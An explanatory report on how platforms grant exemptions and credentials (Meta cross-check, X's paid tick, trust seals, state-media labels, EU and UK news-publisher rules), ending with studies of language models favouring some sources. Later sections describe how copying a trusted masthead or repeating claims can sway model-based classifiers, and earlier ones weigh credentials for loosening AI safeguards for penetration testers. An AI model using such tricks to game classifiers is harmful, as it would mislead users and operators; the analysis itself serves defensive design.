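Hiding severe content during review would have done the most to prevent a repeat of the Neymar case. It would spare the victim millions of views if the first decision is right, and the poster would lose some hours of visibility if it is wrong. For less serious violations, the Oversight Board suggested milder steps, such as slowing a post's spread. Meta said it already removed some severe content, which is hard to reconcile with the Board's finding that cross-checked content stayed fully accessible.

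The Board wanted separate systems for business partners and public-interest speakers so that the two groups would not compete for the same reviewers. Meta objected that some accounts belong in both categories, as a newspaper that buys advertising might. An operator can still classify such an account by the reason for its exemption. The newspaper's reporting would go to reviewers who know the region and have no commercial duties, and a dispute about its adverts would go elsewhere.

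The disagreement over marking accounts publicly was harder to settle. The Board argued that users should know which accounts get special treatment, so that they can hold those accounts and Meta to the rules. Meta feared that a mark would attract hijackers. An account whose harmful posts stay up for days is worth more to a hijacker, but the Board pointed out that many people already assume celebrities have such protection. It proposed stronger account security, and opt-in marking for human-rights defenders and others at risk. Meta also refused to let people apply for a place on the list, arguing that adversaries would try to game the process.

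According to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*, Meta cut the technical corrections list by 55% after setting clear criteria. It also cleared the backlog on the list-based path. For 90% of the cases created in the first half of 2023, resolution took 96% less time than in the second half of 2022. A cut of that size would reduce a five-day wait to about five hours. The figure leaves out the remaining 10% of cases, which may include the longest delays, and it doesn't measure whether the faster decisions were right.

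In April 2024 Meta renamed the list-based path Sensitive Entity Secondary Review. Meta's description of it, updated that November, still listed "advertisers of high value" among the eligible accounts, along with human-rights defenders and political dissidents. Users could use a form to ask Meta to leave them off the list, but Meta would not confirm whether they had ever been on it.

According to *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025), Meta's cross-check teams asked the Board in March 2025 how to cover more users. Meta then invested further in Dynamic Multi Review, which doesn't depend on a list. Several people review a post, and the majority decides. The number of reviewers depends on factors such as how widely the post is spreading and how much harm it could do. If three reviewers each err independently 10% of the time, their majority decision is wrong about 2.8% of the time,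 whether or not the post breaks the rules. The list-based path in the earlier example left up 19% of violating posts, so a majority vote misses far fewer violations, though it protects somewhat less against wrongful removal.

### Leniency towards large advertisers

The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects four investigations that Reuters published in November and December 2025, based on Meta's internal documents. They describe similar leniency in advertising. Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more for their adverts. It blocked small advertisers only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, but left some "High Value Accounts" open after more than 500 strikes.

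A large advertiser deserves some extra allowance because it runs more adverts and so attracts more mistaken flags. But a fair allowance would depend on the share of its adverts that break the rules. In 2024 Meta found that more than half of the adverts from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, violated its rules on deceptive practices. Meta charged the company more but kept it as a customer, and told Reuters that it later cut ties.

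Meta also protected the 11 large agencies through which it sells most of its advertising in China. When a classifier flagged an advert from one of their accounts, the advert kept running until a person reviewed it. If staff were busy, the review could take days or never happen. Meta called the arrangement "whitelisting" or "mistake prevention", and it worked much like the list-based path of cross-check. Meta acknowledged in one internal document that the delay was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives".

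The agencies rented their protected accounts to smaller resellers, who rented them to almost anyone. A Reuters reporter told three resellers that he wanted to run banned adverts, and each supplied an account for $30 or less plus a commission. His adverts, which promised returns of 10% a week, reached more than 20,000 users. The test shows that protected accounts were cheap and easy to rent. It doesn't show that the protection kept the adverts running, because Meta's systems may never have flagged them. Meta had refused to mark cross-checked accounts publicly for fear of attracting criminals, but secrecy is little help when holders advertise their protection, as one Chinese agency did by promising customers an "80% lower chance of suspension".

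In May 2025 Meta staff examined 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had run $28 million of violating adverts in the previous month. More than 75% of that spending came from accounts with partner protections. Protected accounts weren't necessarily worse than others, since they may have accounted for a similar share of all Chinese advertising. Meta's response is stronger evidence of commercial capture. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts that made up only $2.8 million of the $28 million, and first checked whether the staff responsible for advertising growth would object.

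Stricter enforcement seems to have worked while it lasted. In the second half of 2024, a special team helped cut banned adverts' share of Meta's Chinese revenue from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and let in new agencies for a time, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

Meta told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view and that it had always meant the team to be temporary. It said the figures in the document about the 800 accounts weren't final, but gave no new ones. It also said it had removed many dozens of accounts, cut user reports of scam adverts by 58% in 18 months, and removed more than 134 million scam adverts in 2025. It said it had blocked or removed 46 million adverts from its Chinese partners over 18 months, usually before anyone saw them. These totals don't measure how long flagged adverts from protected accounts kept running. Meta also deleted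 its public directory of approved agencies and began a review of that programme.

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam adverts. Smalley reported in *European Commission* (2026) that the adverts had appeared billions of times in the European Union. Meta can respond before the final decision. If the Commission confirms the breach, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $9.9 billion based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. In internal documents, Meta had anticipated penalties of no more than $1 billion, compared with about $7 billion a year in revenue from the adverts with the clearest signs of fraud. A fine near the maximum would exceed that revenue.

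## Deciding what an applicant must prove: verified accounts

The operator has to decide what applicants must prove to get a credential, whatever it switches off. A credential can attest to five facts about an applicant: identity, affiliation, competence, past conduct and payment. Meta tolerated violations from some advertisers because they spent heavily, but spending proves only that an advertiser has money.

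A penetration tester who asks an AI company for looser safeguards might offer five kinds of evidence. A passport shows who the tester is, a letter from a security firm shows whom the tester works for, and an exam certificate is evidence of competence. Two years of requests without a violation are a record of past conduct, and a subscription is proof of payment. None of these facts guarantees another. A skilled tester may be a criminal, an employee of a respected firm may be incompetent, and someone with a spotless record may be using a false name.

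People still infer one fact from another, and designers build that inference into software when they use a single "verified" label to cover them all. The blue tick on Twitter (now X) has gone wrong in three ways because of this.

### A correct tick in the wrong hands

Twitter introduced its verification tick in 2009 to stop people impersonating celebrities. Staff confirmed who was behind an account before awarding one, and only "notable" people could get it. Twitter repeatedly said the tick was not an endorsement, but this had limited effect. According to *What sets Verified Users apart* (2019), users confused authenticity with credibility because the tick was rare and prominent. Twitter suspended applications after critics accused it of verifying political extremists.

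Other evidence suggests that people are less easily confused. Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues (2019), in *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, found that a tick on an unfamiliar account made no significant difference to whether people would share its posts or act on them. But the experiments did not test accounts that appear to belong to someone the reader already trusts, where a tick probably matters most.

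On July 15, 2020, intruders took over the verified Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and many others, and promised to double any bitcoin that readers sent. The New York State Department of Financial Services found that the intruders had phoned Twitter employees, claimed to be from the IT department, and tricked four of them into handing over login details, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. The National Law Review's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Report on Recent Twitter Hack* (2020) reports that the intruders took more than $118,000 and that a 17-year-old led the attack. The department largely blamed Twitter's poor security and, as The Washington Times (2020) reported, called the intruders "unsophisticated cybercriminals".

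Twitter had verified these accounts correctly, including Obama's, so a stricter identity check at admission would have made no difference. The tick recorded who owned the account when Twitter checked, but readers took it as evidence of who was writing that afternoon. Any exemption attached to the account would also have gone to the intruders. Proof of identity at admission does little good unless binding keeps other people out afterwards.

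### A tick for anyone who paid

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and on November 9 the company began selling the tick as part of a $7.99 monthly subscription. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) reports that buyers then posed as Donald Trump, the basketball player LeBron James, the games company Valve and the drug company Eli Lilly. One buyer announced free insulin in Eli Lilly's name. Twitter paused the sales after two days. Before the launch, employees had written a long document warning that people could abuse the feature, but management largely ignored the warning.

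The new tick looked the same as the old one, so people could easily mistake it for proof of identity when it proved only payment. A fee deters some abuse, because a spammer who makes $5 a month from each account would lose money paying $7.99. But an impersonator may need only one account, and the 2020 scam took in enough to pay for a tick for more than 1,200 years. A former Twitter employee told the Commission that governments running manipulation campaigns would find the cost trivial.

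When sales resumed in December, subscribers needed a confirmed phone number and an account at least 90 days old, with no recent changes to its profile. The age requirement adds a little evidence of past conduct, but an adversary can open accounts and wait 90 days.

Reviewers also looked for signs of impersonation. Using the company's figures for staff and applications, the European Commission calculated that each review took at most 53 to 79 seconds on average. Reviewers may have spent longer on suspicious accounts. Still, a reviewer can notice a copied profile picture in a minute but cannot establish who somebody is in that time.

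In 2023 the company began introducing voluntary checks of government identity documents. Accounts that passed were labelled "ID verified" and other subscribers "verified", but both had the same blue badge. The new rules also allowed anonymous and fictitious accounts to have the badge, provided they didn't impersonate a real person or organisation.

### A tick that brought greater reach

Along with the tick, subscribers got priority in search, mentions and replies. The company said this would "help lower the visibility of scams, spam and bots". In April 2023 it began removing the tick from people who had earned it under the old rules and did not subscribe. By October it was selling three levels of subscription, and each more expensive level gave replies a larger boost.

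The boost had much the same effect as an exemption from a spam filter. X's ranking system now used payment as evidence of good conduct, although a scammer with a profitable scheme can pay more easily than many honest users. A stranger could now buy the kind of prominence that well-known people had once had because readers knew them, along with the badge that used to mark them, and nothing on the page showed that the stranger had paid. France's campaign finance regulator treated the boost as a form of advertising and barred political candidates from using it in the six months before an election.

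### The European Commission's decision against X

On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, including €45 million for its blue tick. The Act does not require platforms to verify their users, but it prohibits interfaces that deceive them. The rest of the fine was for X's poor advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers' access to data.

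The Commission found that X's design led people to believe X had meaningfully vetted accounts when it had not. X had kept Twitter's badge and the word "verified" while removing the checks behind them. Its explanation of what the badge now meant was three clicks from the main feed. X also boosted subscribers' replies without disclosing it, which added to the deception. In a risk assessment, X had acknowledged that some users might mistakenly think it had verified subscribers' identities. It told the Commission that it had not researched how users understood the badge.

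X contested the findings on ten grounds. It argued, among other things, that the Commission had issued no guidance on the rule, that media coverage had made the change well known, and that nobody had tested whether the design deceived the average European user. It also pointed to failures in Twitter's old system. In 2021, for example, Twitter tried to open verification to more users, but stopped after heavy demand and after verifying some fake accounts.

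The Commission accepted that the old system made mistakes and that a policy which merely reduced the number of fake accounts might be reasonable. It objected that calling accounts "verified" was an absolute claim, which X's checks could not support.

The evidence on whether users understood the tick was mixed. Early in the investigation, Germany's regulator told the Commission that X's explanation was transparent and that media coverage should have made users somewhat aware of the change. *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 299 people and found that more than half wrongly believed a blue tick still required proof of identity. X objected that the sample was small and American, and that the survey took place soon after the change. These are good reasons not to apply the exact figure to Europe in 2025, but an impersonator would have plenty of potential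 victims even if only a tenth of users made the mistake.

Over 80% of respondents also misunderstood the gold and grey ticks, which Twitter had recently introduced for companies and governments. Giving each kind of credential its own colour was therefore not enough to make the differences clear.

The Commission ordered X to end the deception. It said X should stop describing users as verified without a reliable check, explain the tick more prominently, and end the misleading boost. To meet the first demand, X could either check users properly or change the label.

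X has challenged the fine in court while negotiating over the remedy. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three cases that X's companies and Musk filed on February 16, 2026. In March, X proposed changes to the tick in the European Union, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's X proposes verification fix to resolve €120M EU dispute, report* (2026). In July, the European Commission accepted a plan from X that covers only the advertising archive and researchers' access (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). That month the European consumer group BEUC complained that scammers could still rent the badge and its extra reach from $3 a month.

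In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case. The Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

### Whether scammers buy ticks

Xiao and colleagues also checked which of 2.85 million active Twitter accounts had a tick in November 2022, just before the change, and checked again the following January. Accounts that promoted cryptocurrency were more likely than others to have gained a tick. The researchers took this as a sign that some people were exploiting the public's misunderstanding of the tick.

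That is plausible, but promoting cryptocurrency isn't necessarily fraud. Accounts that posted conservative views or praised Musk were also more likely to have gained a tick, and many of their owners may simply have wanted to support the company. The data also cover only the first weeks of paid ticks.

The Commission collected individual cases of fraud. In one, a traveller seeking a refund wrote to what seemed to be the booking company's account on X. The account was a fake with a tick, and its operator tried to defraud the traveller. BEUC asserts that nearly all the accounts pushing dubious investments on X have ticks, but it gives no measurements.

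Even if BEUC is right, few subscribers may be scammers, because anyone who wants a large audience has a reason to buy the boost. Suppose X had a million subscribers, and 950 of its 1,000 investment scammers had ticks. Fewer than one subscriber in 1,000 would then be a scammer. An operator deciding whether to exempt tick-holders needs to know the share of subscribers who are scammers, weighted by how much each scammer posts.

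### Adverse selection and website trust seals

A credential can go mostly to people who will misuse it, even when its issuer rejects some of them. Economists call the underlying problem adverse selection. When a provider can't tell applicants apart, the ones it least wants are often the most eager to apply. For example, people who expect to fall ill have the most reason to buy health insurance.

In *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) studied the seals that websites display to reassure visitors. He compared the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, with the results of SiteAdvisor, whose robots checked downloads for spyware and entered single-use email addresses into forms to see whether spam arrived (Edelman, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*). Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy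 as sites without one.

Edelman argues that TRUSTe issued seals without much checking, so they attracted sites with something to hide. An issuer that is paid only for the certificates it issues also has little reason to be strict.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 200 of 10,000 websites are dishonest, and 30% of the dishonest sites and 10% of the honest ones apply for a seal. The issuer accepts every honest applicant and rejects a fifth of the dishonest ones. It certifies 980 honest sites and 48 dishonest ones, so 4.7% of certified sites are dishonest, compared with 1.7% of the rest. Because dishonest sites are three times as likely to apply, the issuer would have to reject two-thirds of them just to make certified sites as honest as the others. If it rejected 95%, only 0.3% of certified sites would be dishonest.

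TRUSTe disputed the study, arguing that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. It also said that some of the sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme, and that it had listed another by mistake.

Tests that were too harsh on all sites would not alone explain why certified sites did worse, but they might if certified sites offered more downloads and sign-up forms, and so had more chances to fail. Edelman allowed for this by comparing only "complex" commercial sites, and still found a significant difference.

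TRUSTe's point about privacy is stronger. If its seal covered only a site's privacy practices, a site could deserve the seal and still distribute harmful software. But visitors who took the seal as a general sign of safety would still have been misled, much like those who took X's tick as proof of identity.

Stricter checks seem to help. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* contrasts TRUSTe with a rival, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements and a seal that appeared to have some positive value.

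Edelman's result is most likely to carry over when people choose whether to apply, dishonest applicants gain more than honest ones, and the issuer checks little. X's tick meets these conditions, and X also earns money from every subscriber. The result is less likely to hold for a security-research programme that vets applicants carefully. Penetration testers whose work a classifier blocks every day have a strong reason to apply, which narrows the gap between honest and dishonest application rates. The result also applies less well to lists like Meta's cross-check, where the operator chose the members itself, though commercial interests distorted that choice in other ways.

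An exemption may be unjustified even if admission checks overcome adverse selection. Suppose careful admission cuts a group's misuse from one request in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The credential is then very informative, but the misuse rate is still too high for the full exemption in the earlier invented example, which broke even at one malicious request in 45,000. The operator would have to improve admission further or narrow the exemption.

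### Matching the proof to the exemption

The operator should base the proof it requires on the mistake the exemption is meant to correct. If an impersonation filter keeps removing a celebrity's real account, proof of identity solves the problem. If a spam filter keeps flagging a weather service because it posts every few minutes, a record of harmless posting is more useful than proof of identity.

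An applicant who wants exploit code for penetration testing needs to provide several kinds of proof. A verified identity lets the operator trace and ban someone who misuses the code, affiliation supports the claim to be doing security work, and past conduct may reveal earlier abuse. Working for a security firm doesn't prove that the owner of a particular system has agreed to a test, so the operator needs separate evidence of the owner's consent before it helps with an attack on a live target.

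Asking for too much proof also does harm. An identity check can shut out dissidents and others with good reason to stay anonymous. An anonymous account with a long, clean record may deserve an exemption from a spam filter as much as a named account does.

The operator should record each fact separately, with the date and method of the check, and specify which facts each exemption depends on. If the record contains only a "verified" field, an engineer who adds an exemption years later may not know whether the field refers to a passport check or a credit card payment.

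| Attested fact | Exemptions it can justify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Relief from impersonation filters. With other proof, access to dual-use help | Doesn't reveal intentions, and someone else may be using the account |
| Affiliation | Help with the organisation's normal work, such as virology questions from a vaccine laboratory | The holder may leave, or the organisation may be a front |
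| Competence | Priority for reports in the holder's field. With identity and affiliation, specialist dual-use help | Skilled adversaries have it too |
| Past conduct | A higher threshold in spam filters, and gradual widening of other exemptions | An adversary can behave well until the exemption arrives |
| Payment | Higher limits on volume, if the fee exceeds what a spammer earns per account | Doesn't deter lucrative or state-funded misuse, so it can't justify an exemption where the harm is serious |

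## Deciding which news outlets qualify: state-affiliated media

News outlets have a strong case for exemption because reports on war, terrorism and crime contain much of the material that classifiers are built to detect. A broadcaster covering a massacre may show the killers' own video, and an article about a banned group may quote its leaders at length. A classifier will often flag such reports along with the propaganda itself. Before exempting an outlet, though, an operator needs to know who decides what it publishes, and passports, staff lists and clean records can't establish that.

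Some outlets serve a government, and an exemption would help them spread its propaganda. They usually pass ordinary checks because they are real companies with offices, editors and trained reporters. An operator may also favour officials over journalists, as Meta did in its cross-check program.

### Funding and control

A state-funded outlet receives money from a government or from a charge that the law imposes on the public. In a state-controlled outlet, officials can direct the coverage or replace editors who resist. In an editorially independent outlet, the editors decide the coverage. Funding and control often go together, but British households pay for the BBC through a compulsory licence fee, and its editors choose its stories. A private outlet that takes no public money can still follow officials' orders if its owner depends on government contracts.

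*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) used ratings from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses each media company's funding, ownership and editorial control. The database has seven levels, and one of the three most controlled is "captured private". In 2025 it rated China's Xinhua and Qatar's Al Jazeera as controlled and South Korea's Yonhap as independent. Although Hungary belongs to the European Union, all the Hungarian state-media pages in the paper's data came from outlets rated as controlled. An operator that checked only for outlets tied to hostile foreign governments would miss them.

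### Twitter's labels

In August 2020 Twitter began labelling "state-affiliated media", starting with outlets from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Its definition covered outlets whose editorial content a state controlled through money, political pressure or power over production and distribution. Twitter said it would not label publicly funded outlets with editorial independence, and gave the BBC and the American radio network NPR as examples. It also stopped recommending the labelled accounts, so they were treated more strictly than other accounts instead of being exempted.

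In April 2023, under Elon Musk, Twitter labelled NPR "US state-affiliated media" and removed it from the examples of independent outlets in its policy. NPR received less than 1% of its annual budget directly from the federal government. Musk conceded to an NPR reporter that the label might be inaccurate, and Twitter changed it to "government-funded". Twitter also labelled the BBC "government-funded", then changed the label to "publicly funded" after the BBC objected. NPR stopped posting on Twitter. Later that month Twitter removed all its state-media labels, including those on Xinhua and the Russian broadcaster RT.

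Twitter had replaced a test of control with a test of funding. Funding is easier to check, because it appears in an outlet's accounts, but it doesn't separate the BBC from a government mouthpiece. After an outcry over the new labels, Twitter dropped both them and the old ones, and readers lost a warning about outlets that governments controlled.

### What the labels changed

The labels seem to have reduced the spread of state media. Fan Liang, Qinfeng Zhu and Gabriel Miao Li (2022) analysed 49,926 tweets from 30 Chinese media accounts from before and after Twitter introduced its labels. Sharing fell immediately and stayed lower, particularly for political news. But Twitter also stopped recommending labelled accounts, which could explain some of the fall.

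Facebook introduced similar labels in 2020. Patricia Moravec, Avinash Collis and Nicholas Wolczynski (2024) found that shares of labelled posts from Chinese state media fell by 34% and likes by 46%. Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross (2020) tested labels on a misleading RT video about an election. The labels reduced the video's influence on viewers only when they were prominent enough to notice.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that likes and reposts for 12 Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets rose by 70% in the 90 days after Twitter removed its labels, compared with the 90 days before. Twitter had also begun recommending such accounts again and was changing its ranking system in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of removing the labels.

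With effects this large, wrongly labeling an independent broadcaster might cut sharing of its content by a third, while failing to label a propaganda outlet might give it a much larger audience.

### Self-declaration under the European Media Freedom Act

Since August 2025, Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act has given news outlets a chance to respond before a very large platform removes or demotes their work. *Article 18 ‘Media privilege’*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains that the aim is to reduce wrongful removals of legitimate news.

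To qualify, an outlet makes a declaration to the platform. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the outlet declares that it:

- is a media service provider and publishes the ownership details the Act requires
- is editorially independent of EU governments, political parties, other countries and any bodies those countries control or finance
- answers to a national regulator or follows a widely recognised system of press standards
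- does not publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control.

The platform accepts or rejects the declaration. Before it removes or demotes an accepted outlet's content for breaking the platform's terms, it must send the outlet its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis. The platform still makes the decision. It doesn't have to wait when dealing with illegal content, protecting children or reducing the "systemic risks" covered by the Digital Services Act. Those risks include harm to elections and public debate, so a platform might use this exception quite often.

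Because most views come early, the 24-hour wait helps a dishonest outlet with a false story as much as it helps an honest outlet.

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) recommend a form with checkboxes, an electronic signature and a test to keep out bots. Outlets may attach evidence, but a platform shouldn't reject a declaration for lacking it. This makes the process manageable for freelancers, whom the Act also covers, but it also lets a dishonest outlet apply with almost no effort.

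An outlet's declaration that it is independent is the hardest to check. If a platform reasonably doubts that an outlet answers to a regulator or press council, the Act requires the platform to ask that body. The Act has no equivalent rule for doubts about independence. The guidelines partly address this by letting fact-checkers and other civil-society groups report false declarations, which the platform should then raise with the regulator or press council. But if a government controls both the outlet and the regulator, the regulator may vouch for the outlet.

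Under the AI condition, an outlet can publish AI-generated articles and keep its protection if it subjects them to human review or editorial control. That work happens inside the newsroom, so a platform can't tell from the articles whether an editor checked each one or approved them in bulk without reading them.

Under the guidelines, a platform deciding whether to accept an outlet should also consider only the declared facts, not whether the outlet's content breaks the platform's rules. It should withdraw acceptance only if one of those facts is no longer true. This prevents a platform from using content disputes to strip critical newspapers of protection. But an independent outlet that repeatedly publishes false stories also keeps its status, and can claim another 24 hours each time the platform acts under its terms.

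The commercial broadcasters' association ACT (2025) worried less about dishonest outlets than about platforms, which it feared would accept an outlet's declaration and then use it to demote the outlet. It asked for a public register of accepted outlets. In its guidelines, the Commission asks platforms to publish declarations in machine-readable form, which would help outsiders find false ones. The civil-liberties group Liberties argued in its *Submission to the Targeted Consultation on Article 18(9) EMFA* (2025) that outlets shouldn't lose protection over gaps in their country's regulation. The guidelines let an outlet rely on either a regulator or a press council.

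Platforms have applied the rule unevenly. EBU (2026), the association of public broadcasters, found in March that Meta let an organisation declare all its Facebook and Instagram accounts on one simple form. YouTube required a separate declaration for each account, and TikTok asked outlets to complete a Word document and email it. A month earlier, EBU had complained in *Commission guides Big Tech through EMFA* (2026) that platforms were still falling short of their obligations. EBU represents the outlets that benefit from the rule, so its complaints are better evidence of inconvenience than of abuse. The annual reports that Article 18 requires should be more useful, because platforms must state how many declarations they rejected or later invalidated, and why.

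### Recognised news publishers in the United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 protects "recognised news publishers". Platforms that fear fines for missing illegal content have a reason to remove too much, so the Act keeps these publishers' content outside its main safety duties. The largest platforms must also notify a publisher, give reasons and consider its reply before removing its content. They can remove the content first if it is criminal or would expose them to legal liability.

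The BBC, the Welsh broadcaster S4C and licensed broadcasters that publish news qualify automatically. Any other publisher must have news as its main purpose, exercise editorial control, have a UK address, handle complaints, disclose who controls it and follow a standards code, which it may write itself. These loose requirements avoid state licensing of newspapers, but they also make the status easy for a dishonest publisher to claim.

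Unlike Article 18, the UK law has no test of independence from governments. It excludes banned terrorist organisations and anyone under UK sanctions. RT's parent company has been under sanctions since March 2022, so it can't qualify. A new company with the same backers could qualify until the government sanctioned it too. A sanctions list is clear and easy for software to check, but it covers only organisations that ministers have already identified.

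The duty to notify publishers applies only to platforms that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, places in its top category. Ofcom had planned to publish its register of those platforms in summer 2025, but moved the target to July 2026 after a legal challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation. Because of the delay, there is little evidence about how platforms handle disputed claims to be a publisher.

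### Doppelganger: cloned newspapers

An adversary can also exploit a newspaper's reputation by impersonating it, without applying for anything. In September 2022 EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, exposed a Russian campaign, which it called Doppelganger, that had cloned the websites of at least 17 news organisations, including *Bild* and *The Guardian*. The operators registered web addresses that closely resembled the real ones, copied the page designs and inserted their own articles, many of which attacked support for Ukraine. Other links on the page often led to the real newspaper. The operators used fake accounts and paid adverts on social media to bring readers to the false articles.

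Meta traced the campaign to two Russian companies, Structura and the Social Design Agency, and the European Union imposed sanctions on both in July 2023. The campaign continued, and in September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 web addresses connected with it, including imitations of American news sites.

The operators impersonated the newspaper without needing to steal its password or fool its regulator. An allowlist that requires an exact match with the newspaper's address would exclude the clone, but one that accepts any address containing the newspaper's name would include it.

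Self-declaration also lets an impostor file in a newspaper's name and supply the contact details for both the newspaper and its regulator. If the platform checks the claim by writing to those addresses, the impostor may answer. The platform should look up both organisations independently before it accepts the declaration.

### Voice of America: a change of control

Matching the address exactly doesn't help if control of an outlet changes but its address stays the same. The US government has long funded Voice of America, an international broadcaster, while the law protected its journalists from political interference. In March 2025 President Trump ordered cuts to its parent agency, the US Agency for Global Media, which put nearly all of Voice of America's staff on leave. The administration accused the broadcaster of bias and waste. In May Kari Lake, the Trump adviser helping to run the agency,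 announced an agreement to use news from One America News, a pro-Trump channel. Staff challenged the changes in court.

State Media Monitor reclassified the agency from independent to controlled in 2025. If that rating is right, this was capture.

When Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to pages collected since 2013, 58.3% of the 15.7 million American state-media pages in their English data, or about nine million, counted as controlled. Under the 2024 ratings, none would have. An allowlist therefore needs a start and end date for each status, so that software can judge an article by who controlled the outlet when the article appeared. The operator should also recheck an outlet when its owner, chief editor or legal protections change. State Media Monitor updates its ratings yearly, so an operator that waits for the next update could keep exempting a captured outlet for months.

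### Language models that prefer some sources

Several studies from 2026 suggest that language models favor some outlets even without an allowlist. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of stories that had the same meaning but were attributed to different outlets, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. The larger models showed strong preferences and tended to agree with one another. In a second test, the models chose between real articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets on 3,855 events. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles they chose. Telling the models not to be biased did little, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

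The effect also appears in images. *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) tested seven models on screenshots of news articles with the masthead changed. In five of them, the outlet's identity affected credibility judgements more than the quality of the article's evidence did. In a closer study of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, putting a respected masthead above a sensational article with anonymous sources led the model to favour "credible" by odds of about five to one. With a tabloid's masthead above a well-sourced article, it favoured "not credible" by nearly three to one.

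Liao and Cao asked whether the page came from a credible news source, so the models could reasonably give some weight to the outlet's reputation. When they told the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet, the effect fell by 89%. Khan and colleagues' instruction worked far less well. A specific instruction may work better than a general warning about bias, but the tasks and models also differed.

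In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and things, such as two dates of birth for one person. They attributed the facts to invented sources to remove the influence of real reputations. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals, but repetition often had a larger effect. In one small model, Gemma 3 4B, attributing the claims to a government and a social media user moved the answer only 3.4 percentage points towards the government. Repeating the social media user's claim moved it about 33 points towards the user. Across all 13 models, repetition reversed the preference for the government source. A state that publishes the same claim through many outlets could exploit both tendencies.

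State media can also influence a model's answers when it looks up information. Li and colleagues tested four models on 251 disputed territories. Giving a model articles from one country's state media moved its answers towards that country's claims, especially when the articles were in English. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in eight of 16 tests and rose in two, compared with answers given without articles.

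Most of these experiments used small or older models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Mini. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on choosing products, hotels and research papers. In each pair compared, one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When a model chose only one of the two, it chose the worse item 68% of the time if that item came from a preferred website and the better one came from a disfavoured website. With the websites reversed, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. The study didn't test news, but it shows that newer models can still have strong source preferences.

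These preferences don't fully determine what users see, because the search system also affects which sources a model receives. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found, across 55,936 queries, that AI search engines tended to cite less popular websites than Google and Bing did.

A source's reputation can be useful evidence. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) gave models 120 yes/no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, along with web pages of mixed quality. Selecting the more authoritative pages made the answers more accurate. But *AuthorityBench* measured a website's authority largely by its links from other important sites, and a state-controlled broadcaster can have many such links.

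### When such a model is the classifier

None of these studies measured decisions to block content. If the same preferences affect moderation, a trusted name acts as an exemption that nobody granted. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and it scores an article 0.6 under an unknown name but 0.45 under a famous newspaper's. It would block the article only under the unknown name. The operator has no record of this exemption and can't revoke it by editing a list.

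A Doppelganger clone could benefit by copying a real outlet's masthead. A captured outlet could keep benefiting from the reputation it earned under its previous editors. A little-known local newspaper covering gang violence could face stricter treatment than a national one publishing the same report.

The operator can reduce this risk by judging content separately from applying the exemption. The model scores an item with the outlet's name, logo and web address hidden. Ordinary software then checks the account against a dated allowlist and applies any exemption the outlet has. The model can still see whether violent footage comes with reporting and explanation. Hiding the source won't always work, because a logo may run through a video or an article may name its own newspaper. Such marks are easy to copy, and software can't verify them as it can a digitally signed photograph.

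The operator should test the classifier by running the same articles under different outlet names. Suppose it blocks 120 of 1,000 legitimate war reports under an invented outlet's name and 40 under a famous one. The famous name prevents 80 wrongful blocks. The operator should then repeat the test with 1,000 pieces of known propaganda to see how many more the classifier lets through under the famous name.

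## Giving trusted reporters priority: trusted flaggers

Unlike an allowlisted outlet, which gets gentler treatment for its own articles, a trusted flagger gets faster treatment for its reports about other people's posts. An adversary who misuses the credential can therefore get lawful material removed. YouTube pioneered the idea years before the law required it. According to Radel-Cormann, a study for the European Commission found 47 voluntary schemes, which often chose their members by reputation. Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act gave trusted flaggers a legal status.

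### How Article 22 works

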